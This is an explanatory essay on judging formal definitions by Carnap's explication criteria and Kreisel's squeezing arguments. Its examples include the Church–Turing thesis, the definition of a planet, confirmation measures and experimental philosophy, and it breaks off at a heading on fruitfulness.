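# Judging formal definitions by explication criteria and squeezing arguments

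## Why a formal definition needs to be checked against the concept it replaces

Explication is the replacement of an inexact concept with an exact one for a stated purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the word this sense in the 1940s. He called the inexact concept the explicandum and its replacement the explicatum. Scientists, mathematicians and lawyers all do this, usually because the everyday concept is too inexact for measuring something, proving something or settling disputed cases. But a result about the explicatum applies to the explicandum only if the two match closely enough, and writing down a definition does not make them match.

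### Calculating by rule

A clerk doing long multiplication follows fixed steps and needs no ingenuity. Logicians call such a procedure an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for an effective method: it has a finite number of exact instructions; it gives the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake; a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and that person needs no insight. A function is effectively calculable when some effective method gives its value for every input.

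The informal definition is good enough for recognising an effective method, but not for proving that no effective method exists for some task. Such a proof has to cover every possible method, and the word "insight" is too vague for that. Logicians needed such a proof in the 1930s for David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which asked for an effective method that decides whether any given formula of first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some") is provable. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in 1936 that there is no such method. To do so, each first had to replace "effective method" with an exact definition.

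Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described an imaginary machine with a finite number of internal conditions and a paper tape divided into squares, which it scans one at a time. Its current condition and the symbol on the scanned square determine its next move: it may write or erase a symbol, shift one square left or right, and change its condition. A finite table lists these moves. One of Turing's first examples cycles through four conditions: it prints 0 and moves right, moves right again, prints 1 and moves right, then moves right again and returns to the first condition. On a blank tape it prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, leaving a blank square between figures. A function is computable by Turing machine if a machine with one such table produces the function's value for every input.

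Church's definitions look very different. One uses recursive functions, which mathematicians build up from simple functions by fixed rules, and the other uses repeated substitution in symbolic expressions. Church, Turing and Stephen Kleene nevertheless proved that all these definitions apply to the same functions of positive integers.

Turing could then prove that no Turing machine can decide which formulas are provable. But Hilbert had asked about methods that people can follow, so Turing also needed the claim, now called the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute every effectively calculable function. If the thesis were false, some method that no Turing machine can carry out might still solve Hilbert's problem. We therefore need a way to show that the formal concept matches the informal one.

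### Extension, and two ways to miss it

The word "planet" is an easier example for learning the vocabulary. By 2006 astronomers had found several bodies similar to the nine then counted as planets, but they had no binding definition for classifying them. That year the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats this definition as a simple and largely unproblematic explication.

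The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The older concept of a planet had nine known bodies in its extension. The 2006 concept has eight, because Pluto has not cleared its neighbourhood. Two concepts are coextensive when they have the same extension, even if they differ in meaning. Among known bodies, "planet" in the 2006 sense is coextensive with "body that orbits the Sun and is at least as massive as Mercury", though the second phrase doesn't mention shape or neighbourhoods.

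A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to fall under the concept, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. Orbiting the Sun is necessary for being a planet in the 2006 sense, but it is not sufficient, since comets orbit the Sun too. Orbiting the Sun with more mass than the Earth is sufficient, at least among known bodies, because only Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune meet that condition. It is not necessary, because Mars is a planet with less mass than the Earth. A complete definition needs conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

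If the astronomers had left out the condition about clearing the neighbourhood, Pluto would have remained a planet, but Ceres, a round body in the asteroid belt that nobody in 2005 called a planet, would have become one. This looser definition overgenerates against the older concept, because it includes a case that the concept excludes. The definition the astronomers adopted undergenerates, because it excludes Pluto, which the concept includes. Ceres and Pluto are counterexamples, which are single cases on which a definition and a concept disagree. A definition can both overgenerate and undergenerate. For example, "body that orbits the Sun and has a moon" includes some asteroids and excludes Venus.

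The astronomers knew their definition would exclude Pluto and chose it anyway, so the exclusion doesn't show that they made a mistake. Comparing extensions shows exactly where a definition and a concept differ, but whether the difference matters depends on what the definition is for.

With calculable functions there is no short list to check against, and a mismatch can be hard to spot. An early candidate was the class of primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923. In modern terms these are the functions that a program can compute when every loop in it runs for a number of rounds fixed before the loop starts. Addition, multiplication and powers all belong to the class. Then in 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside it that a clerk could still calculate by rule. A later, simplified version takes two whole numbers and has three rules:

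- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

Each step in computing A is mechanical, and the computation always ends. The values A(1, 1), A(2, 2) and A(3, 3) are 3, 7 and 61, but A(4, 4) is far too large to write out. A(n, n) eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function of one variable, so A is not primitive recursive. The primitive recursive definition therefore undergenerates, because it excludes a function that can be computed mechanically. Five years of familiar examples had not revealed this.

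### Why a theorem is not enough

It is easy to show that every function a Turing machine computes is effectively calculable. The machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions, and a clerk with pencil and paper could follow them without any insight. So Turing's definition does not overgenerate. But it might undergenerate, because there might be a function that people can calculate by rule and no Turing machine can compute, just as Ackermann's function is calculable but not primitive recursive.

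Turing offered three kinds of argument that his machines can compute every number that we would intuitively call computable. One was to give examples of large classes of numbers that they compute, including all real algebraic numbers, π and *e*. A lot more evidence of this kind has accumulated since 1936. But a definition can cover every case that people have thought of and still miss one that they have not, as Ackermann showed for an earlier candidate, primitive recursion.

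Turing's second kind of argument was a proof that two definitions are equivalent. This evidence has also grown, since every serious attempt to define effective calculability exactly has produced the same class of functions. Many logicians find this agreement impressive, but the mathematical logician Georg Kreisel did not, and asked in 1965 "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" An equivalence proof shows only that formal definitions pick out the same functions, so if one of them leaves out a calculable function, they all do.

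The remaining argument, which Turing called a direct appeal to intuition, is the one that has persuaded most people. He described a human clerk who distinguishes only finitely many symbols, takes in a limited number of squares at a glance, changes at most one symbol in a simple step, and has only finitely many states of mind that matter to the calculation. He then outlined a proof that a machine can do the work of any clerk with these limits. People can accept this proof and still doubt the description of the clerk, which is not mathematics. Kurt Gödel accepted Turing's definition as correct but objected that the mind is "constantly developing", so that the number of its distinguishable states might grow towards infinity. Turing wrote that all arguments for the definition's match with the intuitive concept are bound to be "appeals to intuition, and for this reason rather unsatisfactory mathematically".

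The difficulty is general, because a mathematical proof whose premises contain only formal concepts cannot yield any substantive conclusion about an informal one. Such a conclusion requires a bridging premise, which links the informal concept to a formal one and which mathematics alone cannot prove. In Turing's argument, the bridging premise is that people who calculate by rule have the limits he listed. For the planets, it would be a claim about what astronomers meant by "planet" before 2006, which cannot be derived from orbital mechanics.

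Writing the informal concept into the axioms does not remove the need for this check. Suppose a logician lays down axioms about effective calculability and derives the Church–Turing thesis from them. Even a flawless derivation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, will convince only those who already accept that the axioms describe effective calculability properly. That is a new thesis of much the same kind as the old one. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich proved a proposition they called Church's thesis from four axioms about systems that move step by step from state to state. Their proposition does not mention effective calculability, so a reader still has to judge whether the axioms cover everything a clerk could do.

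Kleene thought that no one could prove that the formal definition matches the informal concept, because "effectively calculable" is a vague term. Turing had noticed the vagueness too, and in a manuscript he compared "systematic method" to "vegetable", a word that people understand well enough until someone asks about rhubarb or tomatoes. But the easy half of the match, that whatever a machine can compute is effectively calculable, is a good reply to Kleene. The argument for it involves the same vague term, yet in 1990 the logician Elliott Mendelson called it as clear a proof as he had seen in mathematics. The argument also needs a bridging premise, that a person working through a machine's table is following an effective method. This premise usually goes unnoticed because hardly anyone could doubt it. Every argument from a formal concept to an informal one has such a premise, but some of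 these premises are more open to doubt than others.

Church presented his identification of effective calculability with recursiveness as a definition. Emil Post, who was working on the same problem, objected in 1936 that this "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Church was also making a claim about a concept already in use, and that claim could have been false, but calling it a definition made it look like something people are free to stipulate.

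### Two approaches: Carnap and Kreisel

Carnap (1891–1970) was a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted philosophy to meet the standards of the exact sciences. From 1942 until his death he gave most of his time to inductive logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. He wanted to say exactly what it means for evidence to confirm a hypothesis. Scientists used "confirm" loosely, and "probability" meant both the degree to which evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. He introduced explication in a 1945 paper, used it in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), and explained it most fully in the opening chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Because the explicandum (the concept to be replaced) is inexact, Carnap held, nobody can say that an explicatum (its replacement)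 captures it exactly. He asked instead whether the explicatum was a good replacement, judging it by its similarity to the explicandum, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity. The two concepts can be similar enough without applying to exactly the same things. Carnap's own example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, was the zoologists' concept of a fish, which excludes whales although the everyday concept had included them. He would likewise have accepted a concept of a planet that excludes Pluto if it served astronomers better.

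Kreisel (1923–2015) wanted to show that a formal definition was correct, not only that it was a good replacement for an intuitive concept. By 1965 he had written more than 30 papers in mathematical logic, many of them on completeness, the question of whether a set of formal rules yields every conclusion that it should. To answer that question for logic as people ordinarily understand it, he had to connect the formal rules with the intuitive concept of a valid argument, one whose conclusion follows from its premises by logic alone. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, also describe a more immediate provocation. Paul Cohen had recently proved that the standard axioms of set theory do not settle how many real numbers there are, and some logicians concluded that the question had no definite answer. Kreisel thought they were giving up on intuitive concepts too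 early. He made his case in four works from 1965 to 1967, the best known of which grew out of a talk at a London colloquium in July 1965 that Carnap also attended. His method, which he called informal rigour, was to state the evident properties of an intuitive concept and then draw provable conclusions from them. His main example, on logical validity, was what philosophers now call a squeezing argument, in which an informal concept lies between two formal ones and a theorem shows that the formal ones apply to exactly the same cases. Kreisel still needed bridging premises to connect the informal concept to the formal ones, but he held that some of these are evident enough for the result to count as a "philosophical proof" that the definition is correct.

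Someone judging a definition can use both Carnap's criteria and Kreisel's method. The first step is to say which concept the definition is meant to replace and to try the definition on cases, because both approaches need a reasonably clear target. The second is to assess its exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity, since a definition that gets some cases wrong may still be worth having. The third is to attempt a squeeze, which requires two suitable formal concepts and bridging premises that people can accept. The last is to decide what the result shows, on which Carnap and Kreisel disagree. The same order works for proposed definitions of deception, reward hacking (in which an AI system scores well by means its designers did not intend) and human control over AI systems.

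## Saying which concept is meant and testing the definition on cases

Before writing a definition, a person following Carnap's method clarifies the explicandum by saying in ordinary words which concept the explicatum will replace. An inexact concept has no exact description, so this step stays informal, but Carnap said we should "do all we can to make at least practically clear what is meant". In the passage that Shepherd and Justus (2015) quote in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, he suggested giving examples of uses that are intended and uses that are not, perhaps with a short general explanation.

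One of Carnap's examples is the word "salt", as Pinder (2017) recounts in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?* Someone might explain that they mean the household word and not the wider word that chemists use, which makes sodium chloride a sensible explicatum. Without the explanation, a chemist could object that the definition is too narrow because it excludes potassium chloride, which is a salt in the chemist's sense, and the two would be arguing about different concepts. Alfred Tarski, the logician who gave a formal definition of truth in the 1930s, faced a similar choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defined "true" as it applies to sentences, so "true friend" is not a counterexample.

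Brun (2015) points out in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* that clarification starts from a word and arrives at a concept. A word can have several meanings, and an explicatum replaces only one of them. Carnap's main example was "probability", which has two meanings.

Suppose a loaded die lands on six a quarter of the time. A player who knows only that it has six faces says that the probability of a six is 1/6. The owner, who has rolled it thousands of times, says 1/4. They need not disagree, because they may mean different things by "probability". The player is describing how strongly the available evidence supports a six on the next roll, which Carnap called degree of confirmation. The owner is describing how often this die lands on six in the long run. If the player watches a few hundred rolls, the degree of confirmation will move towards 1/4, but the long-run frequency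 will not change.

The two concepts also apply to different kinds of thing. A degree of confirmation relates two statements, a hypothesis and some evidence, while a frequency belongs to a property, such as landing on six. The claim that a particular manuscript is a forgery can therefore have a degree of confirmation, but it has no long-run frequency of its own, because there is only one such manuscript. This would be a good counterexample to a definition of degree of confirmation as long-run frequency, but it is no objection to someone who said at the start that they meant frequency.

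### Popper's die and the two meanings of "confirmed"

In *Logical Foundations of Probability*, Carnap chose to explicate degree of confirmation, which he took to be a probability. But "confirm" is also ambiguous, and he sometimes overlooked this. The philosopher of science Karl Popper exposed the problem in his 1954 paper "Degree of Confirmation".

Someone rolls a fair die out of sight and truthfully reports that it landed on an even number. That leaves 2, 4 and 6, which are equally likely.

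| Hypothesis | Probability before the report | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Not six | 5/6 | 2/3 |

The report "even" supports "six", since it doubles that hypothesis's probability, and it counts against "not six". Yet "not six" is still twice as probable as "six". If the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis were just the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, "even" would confirm "not six" more strongly than it confirms "six". Popper concluded that degree of confirmation cannot be a probability.

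Carnap responded in the preface to the 1962 edition by separating two concepts. One is firmness, or how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence. The other is increase in firmness, or how much the evidence adds to that probability. Philosophers now usually call them absolute and incremental confirmation:

- Evidence E absolutely confirms hypothesis H if the probability of H given E is above some chosen threshold.
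- Evidence E incrementally confirms hypothesis H if the probability of H given E is higher than the probability of H without E.

With a threshold of 1/2, "even" absolutely confirms "not six" and incrementally confirms "six", without contradiction. Carnap admitted that parts of the first edition had failed to keep these two concepts apart, although a whole chapter covered evidence that raises or lowers a probability. Popper was right that increase in firmness is not a probability. A natural measure of it is the new probability minus the old one, which is −1/6 for "not six", and no probability is negative. But the die example does not show that firmness itself is not a probability, and a measure of increase can still be calculated from probabilities.

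Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021) describe a case that distinguishes how firm a hypothesis is from how much the evidence supports it. A figure has a 0.33 probability of being black and a 0.67 probability of being white. Learning that it is a circle brings both probabilities to 0.5. The two hypotheses are now equally firm, but the evidence supported "black" and counted against "white".

The same ambiguity can make a bad argument look valid. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. A short version of the argument starts with the report "even" and ends with a coin in another room:

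1. Evidence confirms any hypothesis that implies it. So "even" confirms "the die landed even and the coin landed heads".
2. Evidence that confirms a hypothesis also confirms whatever the hypothesis implies. So "even" confirms "the coin landed heads".

Step 1 is correct for incremental confirmation, because the report raises the probability of "even and heads" from 1/4 to 1/2. It fails for absolute confirmation, because 1/2 is not above the threshold. Step 2 is correct for absolute confirmation, because anything a hypothesis implies is at least as probable as the hypothesis. It fails for incremental confirmation, because the report leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. So no single sense of "confirms" makes both steps true.

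A word probably covers two concepts if a single case makes people want to answer both yes and no, and a longer phrase such as "more probable than before" removes the hesitation. A word may also be ambiguous if principles that use it each seem obvious but together lead to an absurd conclusion. Vagueness also makes people hesitate, for example over whether a man of average height or slightly above is tall, but usually no pair of longer phrases would settle the question.

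### How much mismatch is allowed

Once the explicandum is clear, a judge can compare it with the proposed definition case by case. Carnap's criterion of similarity requires that people can use the explicatum "in most cases in which the explicandum has so far been used". He added that "considerable differences are permitted".

Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, quotes Carnap's explanation of why zoologists changed the concept of a fish. The older concept applied, roughly, to animals that live in water. Zoologists found that these animals have few other properties in common, whereas cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life have many. They adopted the narrower concept, which Carnap called Piscis to distinguish it from the everyday one that fishmongers could go on using. Piscis excludes whales, which had been clear cases of fish, but Carnap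 did not count this against the new concept, because zoologists can say more that is true of all Piscis than of all animals living in water. The zoology is out of date, since, as Justus notes, biologists today exclude whales mainly because of their ancestry.

Brun argues that an explicatum has to work in the cases relevant to its purpose, and the phrase "most cases" is slightly misleading because Carnap was not counting cases. In botany, for instance, "berry" excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. Botanists can accept this, but a cook who wanted an exact concept of a berry could not. Clarification therefore also includes settling what the definition is for.

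Temperature is another explicatum that conflicts with the concept it replaced. An object whose temperature stays the same can feel warmer to someone at one time than at another because the person's body has changed. Carnap thought people had grown used to letting the scientific concept take precedence over the everyday one whenever the two conflict. That reasonably describes how people treat thermometers, but it doesn't help with a new definition that people don't yet have reason to trust over the everyday concept.

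Several philosophers looked for a general limit on how far the extensions may differ. Joseph Hanna proposed in 1968 that the explicatum should agree with the explicandum on every clear case and differ only on borderline ones. This can't be Carnap's view, because he accepted an explicatum for "fish" that excludes whales, which were clear cases of the explicandum. A weaker rule would let the explicatum drop cases but never add any. Carnap sometimes favored this rule, and once wrote that being too narrow is "a much less serious objection" than being too wide. But he also approved of explicata that add cases, such as the physicist's concept of velocity, which includes a velocity of zero. Brun concludes that no general rule about extensions is adequate.

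The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that the two extensions need not even overlap, and Carnap came to agree. The definitions of whole numbers in set theory show why. Both standard definitions take the empty set, ∅, as zero. Ernst Zermelo made each later number the set whose only member is the number before it, so that two is {{∅}}. John von Neumann made each number the set of all smaller numbers, so that two is {∅, {∅}}. These are different sets, so they cannot both be the number that people had in mind before set theory, and perhaps neither is. But arithmetic works equally well with either definition. In both, zero comes first, every number has exactly one successor, and two plus two is four.

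Robert Stalnaker described a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses, as a function that assigns true or false to each possible world (each complete way things could have been). He also described it as the set of possible worlds where the sentence is true. The function and the set are different objects, but a philosopher can use either description for the same purposes.

A good test of a set-theoretic definition of "two" is whether the familiar truths about two still hold after the replacement. If "two is less than three" came out false, that would be a serious counterexample. It makes no sense to test the definition by asking whether {{∅}} was in the extension of the old concept. Overgeneration and undergeneration are useful tests when both concepts sort the same things, as with fish and planets. Otherwise, whoever judges the definition has to say which statements must stay true.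 Goodman applied his own standard to whole systems of concepts, and Brun objects that this standard doesn't fit easily into a method that replaces one concept at a time.

### Brun's recipe

Brun turns these points into a four-step recipe and works through it using the mineral hardness scale that Friedrich Mohs devised in the nineteenth century.

1. **Identify the task.** Say which use of the word is at issue, which theory the new concept will belong to, and what it is meant to do there. Mohs's scale concerns the comparison "x is harder than y" between minerals. "Hard" here means resistant to scratching, and a mineral that is hard in this sense may still break easily. The purpose is to put minerals in an order that helps people identify them and is robust and easy to use.
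2. **Set the conditions of adequacy.** Some are conditions of similarity. Diamond should come out as harder than most other minerals, and talc as not hard at all. If x is harder than y and y is harder than z, then x should be harder than z, and two minerals should never each be harder than the other. "Softer" should be the reverse of "harder". Other conditions concern usefulness. The concept should cover all minerals, which matters more here than precision, and nobody expects it to explain anything.
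3. **Introduce the explicatum.** State the rules for using it in the terms of the chosen theory. Here, x is harder than y if x scratches y and leaves a visible mark.
4. **Assess the result.** Compare the explicatum with the conditions from step 2. The scratch test does very well on coverage and ease of use. It is less robust, because some minerals resist scratching better on one face, or in one direction, than another.

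That last defect is more than an inconvenience. Kyanite is much softer along the length of its crystals than across them, so a mineral of middling hardness may scratch it in one direction but not the other, and the definition does not specify which direction counts. The definition also does not guarantee the ordering that step 2 required, since whether scratching orders minerals consistently depends on how minerals behave. Brun judges that the scale's other merits outweigh these problems, and this seems right for identifying a rock in the field.

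A definition must meet some of the conditions, whatever its other merits. For example, a definition of hardness that makes diamond soft has failed. Brun says an explicatum also fails if it is ambiguous or leads to contradictions. Most other conditions are matters of degree, and there is no mechanical way to weigh them against each other.

Listing cases in step 2, before the definition exists, prevents its author from choosing only the cases it handles well. In practice people go back and forth between the steps, as Brun acknowledges. They may learn something about the explicandum from a definition that fails. But an author who drops a test case after seeing the result should have a reason other than the result.

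Popper's die can serve as a test case of this kind. If the explicandum is incremental confirmation, the evidence "even" should confirm the hypothesis "six" and count against "not six". The probability of the hypothesis given the evidence fails this test. Many other measures pass it, so philosophers have had to find further ways to choose between them.

### Testing formal measures against people's judgements

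Suppose one experiment raises the probability of a hypothesis from 10% to 20%, and another raises the probability of a different hypothesis from 80% to 90%. Three of the proposed measures give three different answers about which hypothesis has received more support.

| Measure of confirmation | 10% to 20% | 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| New probability minus old | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New probability divided by old | 2 | 1.125 |
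| Z: rise as a share of the largest possible rise | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The choice of confirmation measure matters because some proposed solutions to paradoxes about confirmation work with one measure and fail with another, as Branden Fitelson showed in 1999.

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007) argued for the Z measure in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, partly because it makes confirmation an extension of logical deduction. Whatever the starting probability, Z is 1 when evidence proves a hypothesis and −1 when evidence refutes it. When evidence lowers the probability, Z is the fall as a share of the largest possible fall, with a minus sign. Subtraction lacks this property, since it gives only 0.1 when evidence proves a hypothesis that was already 90% probable.

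These authors also compared the measures with people's judgements, using an experiment that Katya Tentori, Vincenzo Crupi, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson reported in 2007. Schupbach describes the design in *Experimental Philosophy Meets Formal Epistemology*. Each participant, interviewed individually, learned that an urn was either A, which held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, or B, which held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter drew ten balls without putting any back. After each draw, the participant judged how far the sample confirmed each of the two hypotheses, that the urn was A and that it was B. The researchers then calculated what each measure implied and correlated the results with the judgements. Z had a significantly higher average correlation than any of its rivals.

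This is good evidence that Z predicts such judgements better than, say, simple subtraction, but weaker evidence that Z is what people mean by confirmation, because more than one measure evidently fits the data well. Mangiarulo and colleagues cite the 2007 experiment in support of a different measure, which depends on how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

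There may also be no measure of this type that fits ordinary judgement perfectly. Every candidate assumes that confirmation depends only on the probabilities of the evidence and the hypothesis, separately and together. Tentori, Crupi and Osherson (2007), in *Determinants of confirmation*, showed experimentally that people sometimes violate this assumption. In *Second-order probability affects hypothesis confirmation*, Tentori and colleagues also tested and rejected the weaker claim that the assumption holds within a single subject matter. A philosopher who wants a purely probabilistic measure must therefore accept some mismatch with ordinary judgement and say how much is acceptable.

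Schupbach (2010), in *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, adapted the urn experiment to a related concept. Explanatory power is the degree to which a hypothesis explains some data, and philosophers had proposed several measures of it. A coin flip chose between the same two urns, and 26 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh watched ten draws without knowing which urn had been chosen. After each draw they marked on a line, from "extremely poor" to "extremely good", how well each hypothesis explained all the results so far. That made 20 judgements per person and 520 in all. Schupbach converted the marks to numbers between −1 and 1. The students also estimated the relevant probabilities, so Schupbach could calculate each measure twice, once from their estimates and once from the correct values.

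The first draw alone shows how the measures differ. If the ball is black, its probability was 3/4 given urn A, 3/8 given urn B, and 9/16 overall. Popper's measure of explanatory power is the probability of the data given the hypothesis minus the overall probability of the data, divided by the sum of the two. For urn A this gives (3/4 − 9/16) / (3/4 + 9/16), or about 0.14. Another measure, which Schupbach had proposed with Jan Sprenger, compares the probability of the hypothesis if the data occur with its probability if they don't, again dividing the difference by the sum. Urn A has a probability of 2/3 after a black ball and 2/7 after a white one, so this measure gives 0.4.

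Schupbach first used distance to see which measure came closest to the students' marks. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between each mark and the measure's value for that judgement. Correlation would not have been enough, because two sets of numbers can be perfectly correlated and still be far apart. The results below use the students' own probability estimates. The last column is the average of the mark minus the measure's value.

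| Measure | Distance, urn A | Distance, urn B | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schupbach and Sprenger | 5.597 | 5.211 | −0.015 |
| Popper | 5.437 | 6.144 | 0.077 |
| Probability of the hypothesis, rescaled | 5.132 | 5.404 | −0.095 |
| Probability of data given hypothesis, minus overall | 8.563 | 7.726 | −0.098 |
| Glass (coherence of hypothesis and data), rescaled | 15.048 | 14.940 | 0.749 |

Schupbach concluded that the measure he proposed with Sprenger comes significantly closer to people's judgements than any other, because its average gap from those judgements was the only one that did not differ significantly from zero. But a measure can have a small average gap and still be inaccurate, because large overestimates cancel large underestimates. This measure typically missed by about 0.33 on a scale 2 units long. Its lead is less clear when the measures are compared by the size of their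 misses. Across both urns, the plain probability of the hypothesis did slightly better with the students' estimates, and Popper's measure did better with the correct probabilities.

The plain probability did well, so perhaps the students were just reporting how probable each urn was. Schupbach argued against this from the average gap of −0.095, which differs significantly from zero. Each student's probabilities for the two urns had to add up to 1, so they always cancel out on the rescaled line, and −0.095 is the average of all the students' marks. The students therefore rated the explanations slightly below neutral overall, which people reporting only probabilities would not have done. This is some evidence that they were using a separate concept, but it is weaker than it seems because the difference is small.

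The experiment does show that Glass's measure, which treats explanatory power as a kind of coherence between hypothesis and data, matches these judgements poorly. Its distance from the marks was more than twice that of the best measures. As with the confirmation measures, the experiment was more useful for ruling out bad candidates than for choosing between good ones.

### Whether ordinary judgements should count

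Shepherd and Justus argue that philosophers should routinely do this sort of research as part of clarifying the explicandum. They call it explication preparation. Carnap himself suggested a similar method in 1955, when he described finding out what a word means by presenting speakers with possible situations and asking whether the word applies. Surveys can show where a concept is vague, whether a word covers several concepts, and whether irrelevant factors influence people's answers.

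One of Shepherd and Justus's examples is the word "innate". Paul Griffiths and colleagues (2009) asked participants how strongly they agreed that various traits were innate. The descriptions varied whether the trait was hard to change, whether it was typical of the species, and whether the animal was supposed to have it, which gave eight combinations. Participants' answers depended strongly on the first two features and less on the third. Real traits often have one of these features without the others. Shepherd and Justus conclude that a biologist who insisted on preserving all three in one concept would probably end up with a useless one.

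"Intentional" is a less clear case. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that most people say someone caused a harmful side effect intentionally, but that most say a helpful one was not intentional. Later studies found that the answers also vary with question order and personality, and that a sizeable minority judge both kinds of side effect the same way. Some of these patterns suggest that people are using more than one concept. A survey can therefore reveal ambiguities like the one Popper found with a die, including some that no philosopher has thought of.

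Shepherd and Justus say that theoretical aims will guide which features of the old concept to keep, so the surveys do not let the majority decide what the definition should be. Pinder still doubts that the surveys would contribute much. He argues that people who introduce a technical concept start from a theoretical need and already know their field. The astronomers who redefined "planet" looked at the properties of the bodies they had to classify, and a poll about whether Pluto seemed like a planet would not have helped them.

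Koch, in *Carnapian Explications, Experimental Philosophy, and Fruitful Concepts*, replies that an explicatum has to be an improvement. Carnap asked for a concept that is *more* exact than the old one, and nobody can check this without examining the old one. Many proposals to replace a concept also begin with the claim that it is defective. Davide Fassio and Robin McKenna, for instance, argue that the ordinary concept of knowledge is inconsistent because it obeys two principles:

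- If two people have the same evidence for a claim, then either both are in a position to know it or neither is.
- It is rational to act on a claim exactly when one knows it.

Suppose two people have the same fairly good evidence that a bridge is safe. If it collapses, the first will merely get wet, but the second will die. It may be rational for the first person, but not the second, to rely on the claim that the bridge is safe. The second principle then implies that only the first person knows the bridge is safe, which the first principle rules out. Fassio and McKenna propose a revised concept that gives up the principle about evidence. Their case for revision depends on the ordinary concept obeying both principles, which many philosophers deny. Koch points out that a survey could provide evidence about whether it does.

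The reply works better for "knowledge" than for "planet", because astronomers already knew what was wrong with their old concept. A survey is worth doing when the argument for a definition includes an uncertain claim about how people use the existing concept.

Schupbach makes a related distinction between concept engineering and concept clarification. Someone engineering a concept wants a better one for some purpose and may give up similarity where it conflicts with fruitfulness. Someone clarifying a concept wants a clearer understanding of the one people already have, and Schupbach's 2017 work on experimental explication recommends experiments for this second project. An engineer can reasonably object that lay judgement should not bind a technical concept. That objection does not help someone who says that a formula captures what people ordinarily mean by a good explanation, because that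 is an empirical claim and people's judgements are evidence about it.

Philosophers often make claims about what people find intuitive without testing them. In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann defended a formal measure of coherence, or how well pieces of information fit together. They supported it with an example in which one set of information seems more coherent than two others. They conjectured that most experimental subjects would agree, but acknowledged that they had done no empirical research. Shepherd and Justus use this example to argue that if intuitive fit is the goal, someone should collect the intuitions properly.

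It also matters whose judgements are collected. Chemists and cooks mean different things by "salt", so how one group uses the word tells us little about the other's concept. Pinder suggests asking the specialists who will have to use the new concept what they take to be central to the old one, since they are unlikely to adopt a replacement that leaves it out. The choice may matter less for philosophical concepts, since the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports substantial evidence that philosophers' concepts and judgements are more like other people's than one might have expected. But a student's view of what explains a sample of coloured balls is a poor guide to what a physicist counts as a good explanation, so a measure meant for physics would need testing on physicists.

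## Weighing exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity

Zoologists accepted a concept of fish that excludes whales, and so is less similar to the everyday concept, because it let them state more general truths. Carnap's other three criteria help a judge decide whether a definition's benefits outweigh its mismatches. Like similarity, all three are matters of degree.

### Exactness

Carnap wanted the rules for using an explicatum to be exact, so that the explicatum would fit into a "well-connected system of scientific concepts". Brun (2017), in *Conceptual re-engineering*, separates several requirements that Carnap grouped under exactness. Any explicatum must be unambiguous and free of contradictions, and the rules for its use must be explicit. Exactness in a narrower sense is the opposite of vagueness and requires the rules to settle as many cases as possible. One definition can be more exact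 in this sense than another without either being disqualified.

A definition can be exact without symbols. "Cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout life" is ordinary English, but a zoologist can apply it reliably because zoology has rules for "vertebrate" and "gills". Someone who knew no zoology could not, so exactness depends on the system of concepts that supplies the defining words.

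A definition can lose its exactness when people apply it to a new field. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) considers defining intelligence as the ability to make the best use of one's memory. We can fill up a computer's memory or add more, but neither makes sense for a person. The definition would therefore describe different abilities in machines and people.

A judge can test a definition for exactness by asking whether two people who know the system and follow the rules correctly could still disagree about a case. A definition may fail this test if it relies on a word as unclear as the one it defines. For example, the Cambridge Dictionary defines intelligence partly as the ability to "understand and learn well". Chen objects that scientists have no settled definition of "understand" either, and that learning well may mean different things for a person and a machine.

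Exact rules are useful partly because they give the same answer every time they are applied to the same information. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared the predictions of trained professionals with those of simple formulas. In a typical study, counsellors predicted students' first-year grades. They interviewed each student for 45 minutes and could also see school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. The formula used only the school grades and one aptitude test, but it was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Nobody proposed replacing the concept of a promising student with this formula, so it is not an explication, but it shows a benefit of exactness, because its prediction doesn't change when a student interviews well. A formula with badly chosen inputs would be just as exact, but its predictions would be consistently wrong.

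### Fruitfulness: warm, warmer and temperature

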